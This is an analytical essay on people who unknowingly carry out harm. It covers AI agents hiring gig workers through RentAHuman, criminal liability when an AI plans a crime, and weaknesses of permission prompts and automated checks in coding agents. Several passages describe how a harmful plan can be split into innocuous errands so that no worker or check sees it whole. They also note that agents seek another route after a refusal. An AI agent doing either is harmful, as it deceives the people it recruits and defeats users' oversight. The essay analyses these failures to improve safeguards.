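Paying them is also easier, though less so than it first seemed. Banks check who their customers are and can block a transfer. Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, argue that cryptocurrency lets an agent avoid much of this control, because accounts belong to pseudonymous addresses and generally nobody can freeze them. The remaining checks apply mainly when people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money. When Rogers tried RentAHuman in February, the only payment method that worked was a cryptocurrency wallet. But an Iranian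 lawyer who signed up as a worker reports in JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) that payments now run through ordinary cards and bank transfers. These bring back some of the records and checks that a planner would want to avoid. The site also told the lawyer that its tasks were not available in his country.

The need to explain a request may be the barrier that falls most when AI agents can hire people. A stranger who stops someone in the street and asks her to photograph a building has to say why. On RentAHuman, the planner may not need to write a cover story, because workers already know that a machine has no body and needs someone to look. Odd requests are normal there, so one more doesn't make workers suspicious, just as one more telephone order didn't make Hofling's nurses suspicious.

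The JURIST article gives a hypothetical example that combines all three. Someone tells an agent to find out a person's daily routine. The agent asks one worker when that person leaves a building in the morning, another to photograph an address the person visits in the afternoon, and a third to note which car is outside a house at night. None of the workers knows they are helping to track someone. The method is the same as in Krook's five errands, but an agent can write the listings and recruit the workers in minutes.

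### What stays difficult

Many tasks don't get done. Teletica mentions a parcel in San Francisco that nobody had collected after several days, although the job paid $40. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, so the 303 listings offered 12,049 places. Posters had formally filled only about 1–2% of those places. Of 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no worker taken on. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that some posters get what they want during the application and then close the listing without paying. This happened to one of the two, who followed an Instagram page as requested and heard nothing more, but a single trial can't show how common it is. A plan that needs three people in the right places on the same day could easily fail on a site like this.

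Offices and post counters still check people's identity in person. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* lists parcel collections that require identification among the typical tasks. The check would record the worker's name rather than the planner's. That may help an investigator, but the worker would be the first person who has to explain her actions.

The marketplace also keeps records. No worker in the JURIST article's example sees the whole plan, but if one account posts all three errands, the company's database holds all three. Mehta and Deshkumar linked 20 listings to one account even though its display name kept changing, and they downloaded the listings without a password. A recruiter on a private messaging service leaves much less for outsiders to find. Somebody still has to compare the marketplace's listings, and the seven screening rules would not do that because they examine one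 listing at a time.

### RentAHuman by December 2026

According to the homepage, the marketplace had more than 787,000 profiles in early December 2026. The JURIST article gave 776,000 sign-ups in July, so if the two numbers count the same thing, growth seems to have slowed sharply after the first weeks. *RentAHuman*, the company's profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists a team of three. According to the profile, the marketplace now collects data for AI and robotics companies and has been part of an experiment with an AI-managed laundromat. Pérez Colomé reports that only about half of the jobs require a physical body.

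According to the homepage, users can "post anything," and it lists no forbidden tasks. Under its instructions, the poster checks the worker's proof, but the page doesn't describe any check on why the poster wants the task done.

None of these studies and reports documents a case in which someone hired through RentAHuman unknowingly helped to harm another person. The closest evidence is a set of suspicious offers. Infostart's *Már az AI is embereket toboroz* (2026), for example, reports early listings connected with cryptocurrency scams and dubious websites, but identifies no victim. There may have been no such case, since so few tasks have been completed. But if somebody had used the library's opening hours to plan a burglary, the person who made the call would probably never have known.

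## Who is responsible when the person who acted did not know?

Suppose a burglar pays a stranger to ring a library and ask when it closes. The stranger has helped with a burglary, but in most legal systems she has committed no crime, because she neither knew of the burglary nor intended it. Criminal courts hold the planner responsible instead. This works as long as the planner is a human who can stand trial. Assigning responsibility is harder when the person who acted half suspected the truth, or when an AI system did the planning.

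### How the planner becomes the offender

In the English case of *Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse a vial of poison, said it was medicine and asked her to give it to the mother's baby. The nurse did not give it to the baby, but the nurse's five-year-old son found the vial and gave the baby a fatal dose, according to the Australian Attorney-General's Department's *11.3 Innocent agency*. The mother was guilty of murder, as if she had given the poison herself.

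The innocent agent is often an adult. Krook explains that the doctrine also covers people who are insane and people who lack the state of mind the offence requires, a group that includes most unwitting executors. For example, a smuggler who uses an unwitting carrier commits the importing offence when the carrier brings the drugs into the country, even if the smuggler never goes near the border.

The German criminal code has a similar rule, under which a person can commit an offence "through another". Koch (2008) notes that lawmakers deliberately left open when this applies, and that legal scholars describe the planner as using another person as a tool.

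Freie Universität Berlin's *„Salzsäure-Fall“ (BGHSt. 30, 363 ff.)*, a teaching note on a German case, describes a man who sent an accomplice to rob a rival. The man gave the accomplice a flask, said it held a sedative, and told him to make the rival drink it. The flask held hydrochloric acid, because the man wanted the rival dead. On the way, the accomplice opened the flask out of curiosity, discovered the acid and gave up the robbery.

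The planner was guilty of attempted murder through another person, although nobody had touched the victim. On the prevailing German view, his attempt began when he gave up control of events and expected the attack to follow soon. The accomplice went unpunished because he had never meant to kill anyone and had abandoned the robbery in time. If he had gone through with it unaware of the acid, he would have committed the robbery knowingly but the poisoning unknowingly.

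To convict a planner, a prosecutor may not need to prove what the person who acted knew. Under the Australian rule, the planner is liable whether or not that person was innocent. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, similarly covers crimes committed through another person "regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible" (quoted in Ambos, *Article 25 Individual criminal responsibility*). Under such a rule, a court could convict the planners of Kim Jong-nam's killing without deciding what the two women knew.

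### When ignorance stops being an excuse

Someone who knowingly helps with a crime is an accessory, and English courts can punish an accessory like the main offender. Krook cites a 1950 ruling that an accessory must at least know "the essential matters which constitute the principal offence". The accessory doesn't need to know every detail. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability* gives the example of a member of a terrorist organisation who guided a car of men to an attack. He was guilty even though he didn't know whether they planned a shooting, a bombing or something else, because he meant to help with whatever it was.

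For some offences, such as criminal damage, recklessness is enough. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, English courts have asked whether the person was aware of a risk and whether taking it was unreasonable in the circumstances she knew of. A person who never thought of the risk is not reckless in this sense, even if it was obvious to others.

Wilful blindness lies between recklessness and knowledge. The US Supreme Court set out a two-part test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the idea from criminal law. The person must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. English courts can similarly infer knowledge when someone suspected the truth but didn't ask because they didn't want it confirmed.

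If the Ukrainian courier who carried a bomb had thought the package probably contained explosives, and had avoided looking inside for that reason, she would have been wilfully blind. If she needed the fee and never considered what else might be in the package, she was at most careless. The two cases would look the same to an observer, so courts rely on indirect evidence, such as how somebody walked to a washroom.

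British law is stricter with money mules, because under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 a person who moves stolen money can commit an offence if she merely suspects that it came from crime. The Court of Appeal has held that suspicion means seeing a possibility that is more than fanciful, and that vague unease isn't enough. A mule who understood a warning from her bank could therefore commit an offence by making further transfers, though any she made before she suspected anything would remain innocent.

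The law gives much less protection to people who know what they are doing but have been deceived into thinking it is right. Freie Universität Berlin's *Katzenkönig-Fall (BGHSt. 35, 347)* describes how a woman and her friend used staged tricks to convince a suggestible policeman that an evil "Cat King" threatened the world. They then persuaded him that only a human sacrifice would stop it, and he stabbed a woman, who survived. The German Federal Court of Justice held him responsible for attempted murder because he knew what he was doing to her and could have realised that it was wrong. It also treated the two people who had deceived him as principals acting through him.

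### Orders

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, a person who commits a crime under orders is usually still responsible, even though a soldier may face punishment for refusing an order. The order excuses him only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the defence matters mainly for war crimes.

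The statute doesn't define "manifestly". The best-known description comes from an Israeli military court that tried border policemen for killing villagers at Kafr Qasim in 1956. The judges wrote that a manifestly unlawful order is marked as if by a black flag flying over it. Soldiers don't need legal training to recognize that an order to shoot unarmed people on their way home from work is unlawful.

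The soldier's guilt does not reduce his superior's. In BGH (1994), the Federal Court of Justice held members of East Germany's National Defence Council liable as indirect perpetrators of killings at the border with West Germany, even though those who carried out such killings could be fully responsible themselves. German lawyers call such a superior the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

The black-flag test does little to protect victims when the order looks lawful. Suppose a gunner is told to shell an ammunition store, but the coordinates he receives are those of a school. Because of this mistake, he probably lacks the intent that a war crime requires, so he doesn't need Article 33 to avoid conviction. But the test also gives him no reason to refuse, because nothing about the order looks wrong. A planner who hides an order's purpose, or splits the order into ordinary parts, removes the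 sign of illegality that soldiers learn to look for.

### When the planner is an AI system

All these rules depend on finding somebody who knew. Krook argues that there may be no such person when an AI agent plans the crime. In his example, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and it hires people who unwittingly help it set up an illegal pyramid scheme. The agent is not a legal person and has no mind in the legal sense. The user asked for nothing criminal, and the developer did not foresee the scheme. Innocent agency doesn't cover the user, because it applies to people who intentionally bring about the criminal act.

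An English court has already dealt with a crime that an AI system encouraged. Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms* describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor Castle in 2021. The judge accepted that a chatbot's encouragement had influenced Chail, but noted that he had intended to kill before he talked to it. Krook thinks that a human who had said the same things as the chatbot would probably have been guilty as an accessory. The court could still convict Chail because he knew what he was doing.

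Krook considers five scenarios and asks who would be liable in each:

| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent goes beyond a lawful request | No | No | No | Depends on knowledge |
| The user asks for a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, for criminal negligence | Depends on knowledge |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
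| A group of users gives instructions | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | Depends on knowledge |
| Several agents pass tasks down a chain | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | Depends on knowledge |

Of 20 combinations, he counts one in which someone is clearly liable, ten in which liability depends on knowledge, intent or negligence, and nine in which the party is not liable. These totals match his tables only if the two developers marked "unlikely" count as conditional and the one marked "very unlikely" counts as not liable.

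The count overstates the problem. Five of the nine "not liable" results are for the AI agent itself, which can't be liable in any scenario. Without it, only four of the remaining 15 combinations are "not liable". More importantly, the law has a gap only if everyone involved escapes liability, and the count doesn't measure that. In the payment fraud, the clerk, the manager and the payments officer would all be counted as "not liable", but there is no gap because the planner is guilty.

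The table supports a narrower version of Krook's claim. The clearest gap is in the first scenario, where nobody is liable if the workers know nothing. The last scenario has the same gap if the user meant no harm. The unknown user is a different problem, because a criminal is still guilty even if the police can't find them.

Two of Krook's legal points also need correcting. He cites a 1985 ruling to suggest that a user who foresaw a larger crime as possible would be responsible for it. But according to the Crown Prosecution Service, the Supreme Court rejected that approach in *R v Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. This makes the gap somewhat wider. Krook also writes that people who help to prepare a robbery are generally immune if it never takes place. He relies on a 2006 report, but the Serious Crime Act 2007 has since made it an offence to intentionally assist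 a crime, even if nobody commits it. An unwitting worker would still not be guilty of this offence, because she does not intend to assist a crime.

### Should the deceived worker be liable anyway?

To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and workers where the risks of AI agents are common knowledge. Under strict liability, a person is responsible for the result even if she did not intend it and was not careless. Krook says such rules encourage vigilance and deter offenders, but he makes that case for developers and gives no separate argument for workers.

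Vigilance helps only if there is something to notice. A worker hired by an agent to buy a backpack, one of the errands in Krook's own example of a planned attack, would see only an ordinary request, however careful she was. Even if only 1 errand in 10,000 served a crime, a worker who did 1,000 errands would have roughly a 10% chance of becoming an offender, and she could reduce that chance only by working less.

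Strict liability could also protect planners. Investigators often need the executor to tell them who hired her and what she did. If she can be convicted even though she didn't know the purpose, she has a good reason to delete the messages and keep quiet.

Limiting the rule to commonly known risks would help, but then it would no longer be very strict. Lending a bank account to a stranger is widely known to be dangerous, so a court could ask whether the worker took reasonable care. Krook suggests this elsewhere in the paper, where he expects that courts may come to require workers to check suspicious instructions from AI agents, such as a request to accept a huge money transfer. That seems a much better rule than strict liability, because it would spare a worker who had no warning.

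The case for holding users strictly liable is stronger. The user chooses the agent, sets its goal and keeps whatever it earns. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under the Animals Act 1971. But under that law keepers have to pay for damage; they don't become criminals. The comparison therefore supports making the user compensate the victims of the pyramid scheme, but not sending him to prison. Compensation seems fair even if he was as surprised by the scheme as they were.

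Developers can do more than either of them to make an agent safer. Krook would apply strict liability to developers whose agents cause society-wide harm, as the law already does for some chemical pollution. He also draws on Australian law, under which a court can find a company's state of mind in its systems and policies without identifying one guilty employee. A firm that released agents without testing whether they would recruit people for crimes might then count as reckless. Krook accepts that this would require new legislation in Britain.

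### Many hands and the nearest human

Business ethicists call it the problem of "many hands" when an organisation causes harm but no single person clearly did it. Each of the three employees in the payment fraud can truthfully say that they did their job. AI agents add more hands, and, as Krook points out, the harm may come from agents interacting in ways that nobody chose.

When many people share responsibility for a harm, one person can still get most of the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her account, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light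 on the control panel suggested that it had closed, because the light showed only that the signal to close had been sent.

The payments officer is in a similar position, because his name is on the transfer and the information on his screen was wrong. A worker hired by an AI agent could be too. Krook notes that when nobody can trace the user, the worker is the only identifiable human, so the police have a strong incentive to find a way to hold her responsible. Under strict liability, she would be responsible whether or not she knew she was helping to cause harm.

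Elish's idea does not excuse every operator, though. An operator who ignores a clear alarm is at fault even if the machine was badly designed. Blame is misplaced when it exceeds what the person could have known and controlled, which has to be judged case by case.

### When should a person ask?

The philosopher Holly Smith argued in 1983 that when people do wrong out of ignorance, we should look for an earlier moment when they could have informed themselves. If they were at fault for not doing so, they may share the blame for what followed. A doctor who harms a patient because he didn't read the chart is an easy case. It is harder to say when someone without specialist training should have asked questions about an ordinary request.

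The most obvious reason to ask questions is a visible warning sign. Of the people in these cases, Donna Summers, who strip-searched a colleague on a caller's orders, had the strongest duty to ask, because she could see the harm and could have phoned her manager at any time.

Some acts deserve a check even when nothing looks wrong, because a mistake would be severe and checking takes little effort. Changing a supplier's bank details is one of them, now that fraud involving such changes is so common. A clerk can hardly be expected to know how common it is, but her employer can, so the employer should require her to telephone the supplier on a known number and give her time to do so. If she skips the call, much of the fault is hers, though most of it is her employer's if nobody told her about the risk.

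A worker on a hiring platform can ask only the account that posted a task what the task is for, and that account may belong to the person planning the harm. This hardly matters for most errands, because little can go wrong. But if a stranger asks her to find a named person or keep track of when someone leaves home, she should refuse unless she can confirm the reason with someone other than the poster.

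Refusing may not be enough once a person discovers the harm she was being led to cause. The accomplice who discovered the acid avoided punishment by giving up the robbery, but the intended victim was still in danger because the man who wanted him dead could send someone else who might not discover it.

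## What keeps an operator aware of what an action will do?

The accomplice in the German case learned about the acid because he opened the flask. Someone working at a screen can rarely check so directly, and knows what an action will do mainly from what the software shows. Designers have therefore tried several ways to make the effects harder to miss. The best evidence so far is on the most common method, asking people to confirm an action, and that evidence is discouraging.

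### Showing the effect first

In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing everyone aboard. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, explains that the controllers thought the aircraft was descending towards the ship when it was climbing away. Their display did not show how fast its altitude was changing. The designers had left the controllers to work this out by comparing readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, which they had no time to do in combat.

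The permission prompts of AI agents often leave a similar step to the user. Anthropic's Claude Code, a coding agent, runs commands on the user's computer and, in manual mode, asks first. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. Previews of the exact changes appear mainly for file edits.

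A raw command may show an operator very little about what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. In 31 of the 290 reports it analyses, prompts didn't give users enough information to decide. A better prompt would show which files will be lost, who will receive the message or how much money will leave the account. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether the user can undo the action. People already seem to care about this, since it was one of the things that affected whether visitors in Salem's study obeyed a faulty robot.

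Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested prompts that said in plain language what each action would do, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved. In the trial, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions on a day that included a flight. Eleven actions were necessary for the day's tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to decide on every action still approved 40% of the unrequested ones.

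Some of these approvals were reasonable, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which 30 of the 34 people in that group did. But 12 let it read private messages, and 12 let it read bank transactions. Nobody's real messages were at risk, so people may have been less careful than they would be at home. Yan did not compare plain wording with technical wording, so the descriptions may have prevented many other bad decisions that the study could not detect.

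### Prompts that people stop reading

Even a clear prompt works only if the user reads it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company's earlier figure, which Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* repeats, was 93%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence that users don't read the prompts, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

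A research firm hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts.

Anthropic published these results in support of its own product, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people, who may have differed in other ways. Still, users who caught dangerous commands three times as often as these testers would have approved more than half of them.

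Software companies call this approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said that they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were short of time. Operators of reliable machines similarly lose the habit of checking. Many users turn off the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, and 80 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* involved actions that went ahead without a prompt because users had chosen to allow this.

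Yan tested two ways of asking participants less often, which seems an obvious remedy. In one, a language model allowed eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that the participant hadn't requested. In the other, participants first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

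| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions approved when the prompt appeared | All unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, every time | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| A model, then the participant | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The participants' own rules gave the weakest protection. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Fatigue doesn't explain this well, because they saw far fewer prompts than the people who decided every time. Setting rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the trial didn't test that. Yan also recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, which weakens the comparison. People reported a similar sense of control under all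 three designs, which suggests that asking users how safe they feel is a poor way to choose a design.

Users may give plans more attention than single commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval before starting work, users reject 39% of them. Many of these rejections probably concern how to do the job rather than danger, but users must be reading the plans. Asking once about a whole job could therefore work better than asking 50 times about its steps, though the user then won't see the steps. Refusing a single step may not achieve much anyway, because, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal.

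### Thinking before accepting the answer

Another approach, cognitive forcing, adds a step that makes people think for themselves before they accept a machine's suggestion. It comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and deliberate pauses to avoid jumping to a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw a photograph of a meal and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, then picked a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. Most received suggestions from a simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient three-quarters of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

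Each participant worked with two designs, answering 12 scored questions with each. The two simpler AI designs showed the suggestion at once with an explanation, and one also showed how confident the AI was when it was unsure. The other three AI designs used cognitive forcing. One showed the suggestion only if participants clicked a button, one made them wait 30 seconds for it, and one asked for their own answer before showing the suggestion, then let them change it. The table shows the averages for the questions the AI got wrong.

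| When the AI was wrong | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |
| Got both the ingredient and the replacement right | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient, but nearly half still followed the AI's mistake. People without the AI did much better. Forcing didn't significantly reduce the share who followed the AI on the full decision, which included the replacement.

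The benefit disappears when questions with good suggestions are included. Overall, 57% of people found the right ingredient with cognitive forcing, 56% with an immediate explanation and 42% without the AI. These averages imply that forcing also made people slightly less likely to accept a correct suggestion. A firm would therefore have little reason to accept the delay if it worried only about accidental errors, but more reason if a planner might be choosing when the suggestions are wrong.

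Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off between how well a design protects people and how much they like it. People found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the simpler ones. Forcing helped both people who enjoy effortful thinking and those who don't get better at finding the ingredient, but only the first group improved significantly on the full decision.

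With only 12 scored questions per design, participants had little time to form habits. Someone who has to wait 30 seconds before every payment may think about the payment during the first few waits but later use the time to answer email.

### Explanations that sound right

Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which explanations of a machine's recommendations did not help people detect the wrong ones, and others in which explanations made people rely on the machine more. People seem to take an explanation as a sign that the machine is competent in general, instead of checking it for mistakes in the reasoning.

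The food task shows how a sound explanation can support bad advice. If the AI overlooked the rice in a photograph and suggested replacing the carrots, it would still give accurate figures for how much carbohydrate the new ingredient would save and how similar it would taste. The only clue would be that rice was missing from the list of ingredients it had recognised. People are more likely to check the reasons in front of them than to notice a missing item.

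The experiment can't show whether the explanations did any harm, because everyone who received a suggestion also received an explanation. Testing that would require a group that received suggestions without explanations.

Giving people more of the underlying data might work better than giving them reasons. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) had people choose job applicants using a dashboard that showed the data in more or less condensed form. They recommend the less condensed form, partly because people with highly condensed data spent less time on that part of the dashboard. That is weak evidence, since a shorter summary also takes less time to read.

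### Having to answer for the decision

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with another flight simulation, in which they held participants accountable for things like accuracy. Cummings reports that people who had to justify their strategies and results missed fewer events, followed fewer wrong instructions and performed better overall.

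*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar benefit among 52 students who used an automated aid in a simulated combat task. Students made more identification errors with an aid that was right 60% of the time than with one that was right 80% of the time, unless the researchers held them accountable.

By contrast, when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in their earlier simulator study, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more, but they may just have been more careful people. Pilots also answer to an airline and a regulator every day, so an experimenter's demand probably adds less for them than for a student.

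Telling people that they are responsible may not be enough. In the recruitment experiment, participants checked the system's recommendations more when they were told that it could make errors, but not when they were told that the decision was their responsibility. A plausible reason is that a warning about errors gives people something to look for. Skitka's participants also had to give reasons, which demands more than knowing they are in charge.

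Accountability can also lead people to protect themselves rather than others. A payments officer who must justify every transfer will keep a note that the account number matched the supplier file. If a planner has already changed the account number in the file, the note may protect the officer from blame, but it won't stop the money from going to the wrong account.

### Distance on the screen

Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argues that an interface can become a "moral buffer", letting people distance themselves from what they do. One of her examples is a military planning tool with a cheerful cartoon dog as its help feature. Another is APACHE, hospital software that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended it only for consultation, but she warns that overworked staff could come to rely on it and feel that the computer,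 not they, had decided to end life support.

Her evidence for this effect is mostly indirect. She cites Milgram's results on closeness to the victim, but the 70% refusal rate she gives for participants who could see the learner comes from the version in which they also had to touch him. She also didn't test whether the dog made planners less careful. In Holbrook's drone experiments, the robot's appearance hardly affected how often people followed it, so decoration may matter less than she feared.

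Her point about isolation seems stronger. She writes that operators who see only one compartment of an automated system may understand little about the larger purpose of their actions. A more serious-looking screen wouldn't help them. A designer could restore some sign of the person affected, such as a patient's name instead of a bed number, but only if the system holds that information. The obedience experiments give some reason to think this would make people hesitate.

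### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act makes awareness a legal requirement. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess whether someone should get credit. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them, must design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must enable overseers to understand what a system can and can't do, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The article also explicitly requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

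Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them support.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them shortly before then. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

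A legal duty to be aware doesn't give operators a way to be aware. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The recruitment experiment is more favourable to the law, because a warning about errors made people check more, and those who checked more tended to choose better applicants. But Kupfer and colleagues don't report that the warning itself improved the choices. They also argue that oversight requires active assessment and that passive approval is not enough. Most of the testers who approved a dangerous command would have looked like adequate overseers on paper, because they had the authority to refuse it and a button for doing so.

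A stricter rule could require evidence that overseers catch mistakes. A provider or deployer could insert harmless false recommendations and count how many overseers notice them, much as Anthropic's study inserted a dangerous-looking command. Article 14 neither specifies nor prevents such a test.

The article also doesn't cover many situations where people unwittingly cause harm. Software for paying ordinary invoices isn't on the Act's high-risk list, and the Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it wouldn't cover the weapons interfaces that worried Cummings.

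### Consequences that are not in the system

All these designs depend on the software having the relevant information. They should help most when the action itself is harmful. In a ClickFix attack, for instance, the attacker tells the user that a command is a repair. Before she pastes it, the computer could display a warning that the command will download and run a program from an unknown website, which would directly contradict what the attacker told her.

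The system usually has no information that contradicts a cover story. An ideal prompt would show the payments officer the amount, the supplier as recipient, and a warning that he can't reverse the payment. The recipient would be wrong, because the software would take it from the altered file. A 30-second wait wouldn't correct the file, and an explanation that the account number matched would only reassure him.

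Automatic checks have the same weakness. Claude Code's check compares an agent's actions with what the user wants, but the records clerk did want to change the bank details. Yan also built a program that sorts an agent's tools by their likely consequences, using only the names and descriptions developers supply. In a simulation of users' "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools the rules should have blocked, even though nobody had tried to mislead it. A malicious developer could describe a harmful tool as harmless, which Yan did not test.

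Sometimes the system holds a useful fact but doesn't show it to the right person. The firm's software could have shown both the manager and the payments officer that someone had changed the supplier's account three weeks earlier and that nobody had confirmed the change by telephone. They still wouldn't have known it was a fraud, but they would have had a reason to ask about the change.

When a harmful task is split into separate errands, the software may have no information that would reveal the harm to a worker. If her errand helps someone track a stranger, an accurate preview would show only that she is about to send a photograph of a building. If the planner uses a separate account for each errand, the software has no record that connects them.

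## How can an organisation notice harm that is spread over several people?

When the software has no record connecting the parts of a plan, the people who carry them out may still notice something, but the chance is low. Suppose, using made-up figures, that someone who sees a whole harmful plan spots the harm 90% of the time. If five people each see only one part, and each has a 10% chance of spotting something wrong, all five will miss it about 59% of the time (0.9^5), so at least one will notice about 41% of the time. To match the person who sees the whole plan, each of the five would need about a 37% chance.

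The 41% figure is also correct only if the five people's mistakes are unrelated. Suppose instead that half of all plans leave no clue in any of the parts, and that in the other half each person has a 20% chance of noticing. Each person still notices 10% of the time on average, but the group now catches only 34% of plans. If all five rely on the same altered file, and either all notice the alteration or all miss it, the group catches no more plans than one person would.

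Noticing isn't enough either, because somebody has to speak up. If people with doubts mention them only half the time, 41% falls to 23%.

### Training people to be alert

The obvious remedy is to raise each person's 10%. The best evidence comes from phishing, the use of deceptive emails to make people open a harmful link or give away a password. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. In eight of the months between January and October 2023, the hospital sent employees a simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page, except for a control group, who saw only an error message.

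Training reduced clicking on phishing emails by an average of 1.7 percentage points, from about 14% to about 12%. The wording of the email mattered far more. A message about resetting an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, and one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after one month to 56% after eight, so passing one test is weak evidence that someone will pass the next.

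An attacker may need only one click. If 20 employees each have a 14% chance of clicking, and their chances are independent, there is a 95% chance that at least one clicks. If each has a 12% chance, the chance of at least one click is 92%.

Employees completed only 24% of training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. Those who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than those who received one but didn't finish it. This may be because people who finish such lessons are more careful. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished a static page did no better than those who didn't. But answering every question takes more patience than scrolling to the end of a page, so the two groups of finishers may not be alike. The hospital's compulsory annual course didn't seem to help, since people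 who had just taken it clicked about as often as people who had taken it many months before.

Earlier studies at another organisation were also discouraging. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) followed more than 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that this kind of training did not make them more resilient and could make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) reports some benefit, but attributes it to the periodic reminder that phishing exists, because employees rarely read the material. It describes phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge.

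The hospital trial covers one employer and counts clicks, not stolen passwords or reports to the security team. The error message may also have taught the control group something. But these limits don't make alertness look like a better defence for the records clerk in the payment fraud. A notice of a new bank account doesn't need a link, and it resembles her ordinary work more than an email about parking fines does. Ho and colleagues suggest spending the money on technical measures, such as password managers that fill in a password only on the correct website. These work whether or not the user suspects anything, and a firm needs payment checks that do the same.

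### Saying what the task is for

Armies have a long tradition of explaining the purpose of an order. Under mission command, a commander states the result he wants and leaves many of the details to subordinates. The U.S. Army's command manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), says that subordinates should understand the intent of commanders two levels above them. An earlier manual, *ADRP 6-0* (2012), traces the idea to German officers who treated understanding the broader purpose of a task as central.

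The army explains the purpose of an order so that people can adapt when the plan fails, but knowing the purpose could also help them notice a harmful instruction. A gunner who knows only a set of coordinates has nothing to check them against. If he also knows that the target is supposed to be an ammunition store, and his map shows a school there, he can ask about the discrepancy.

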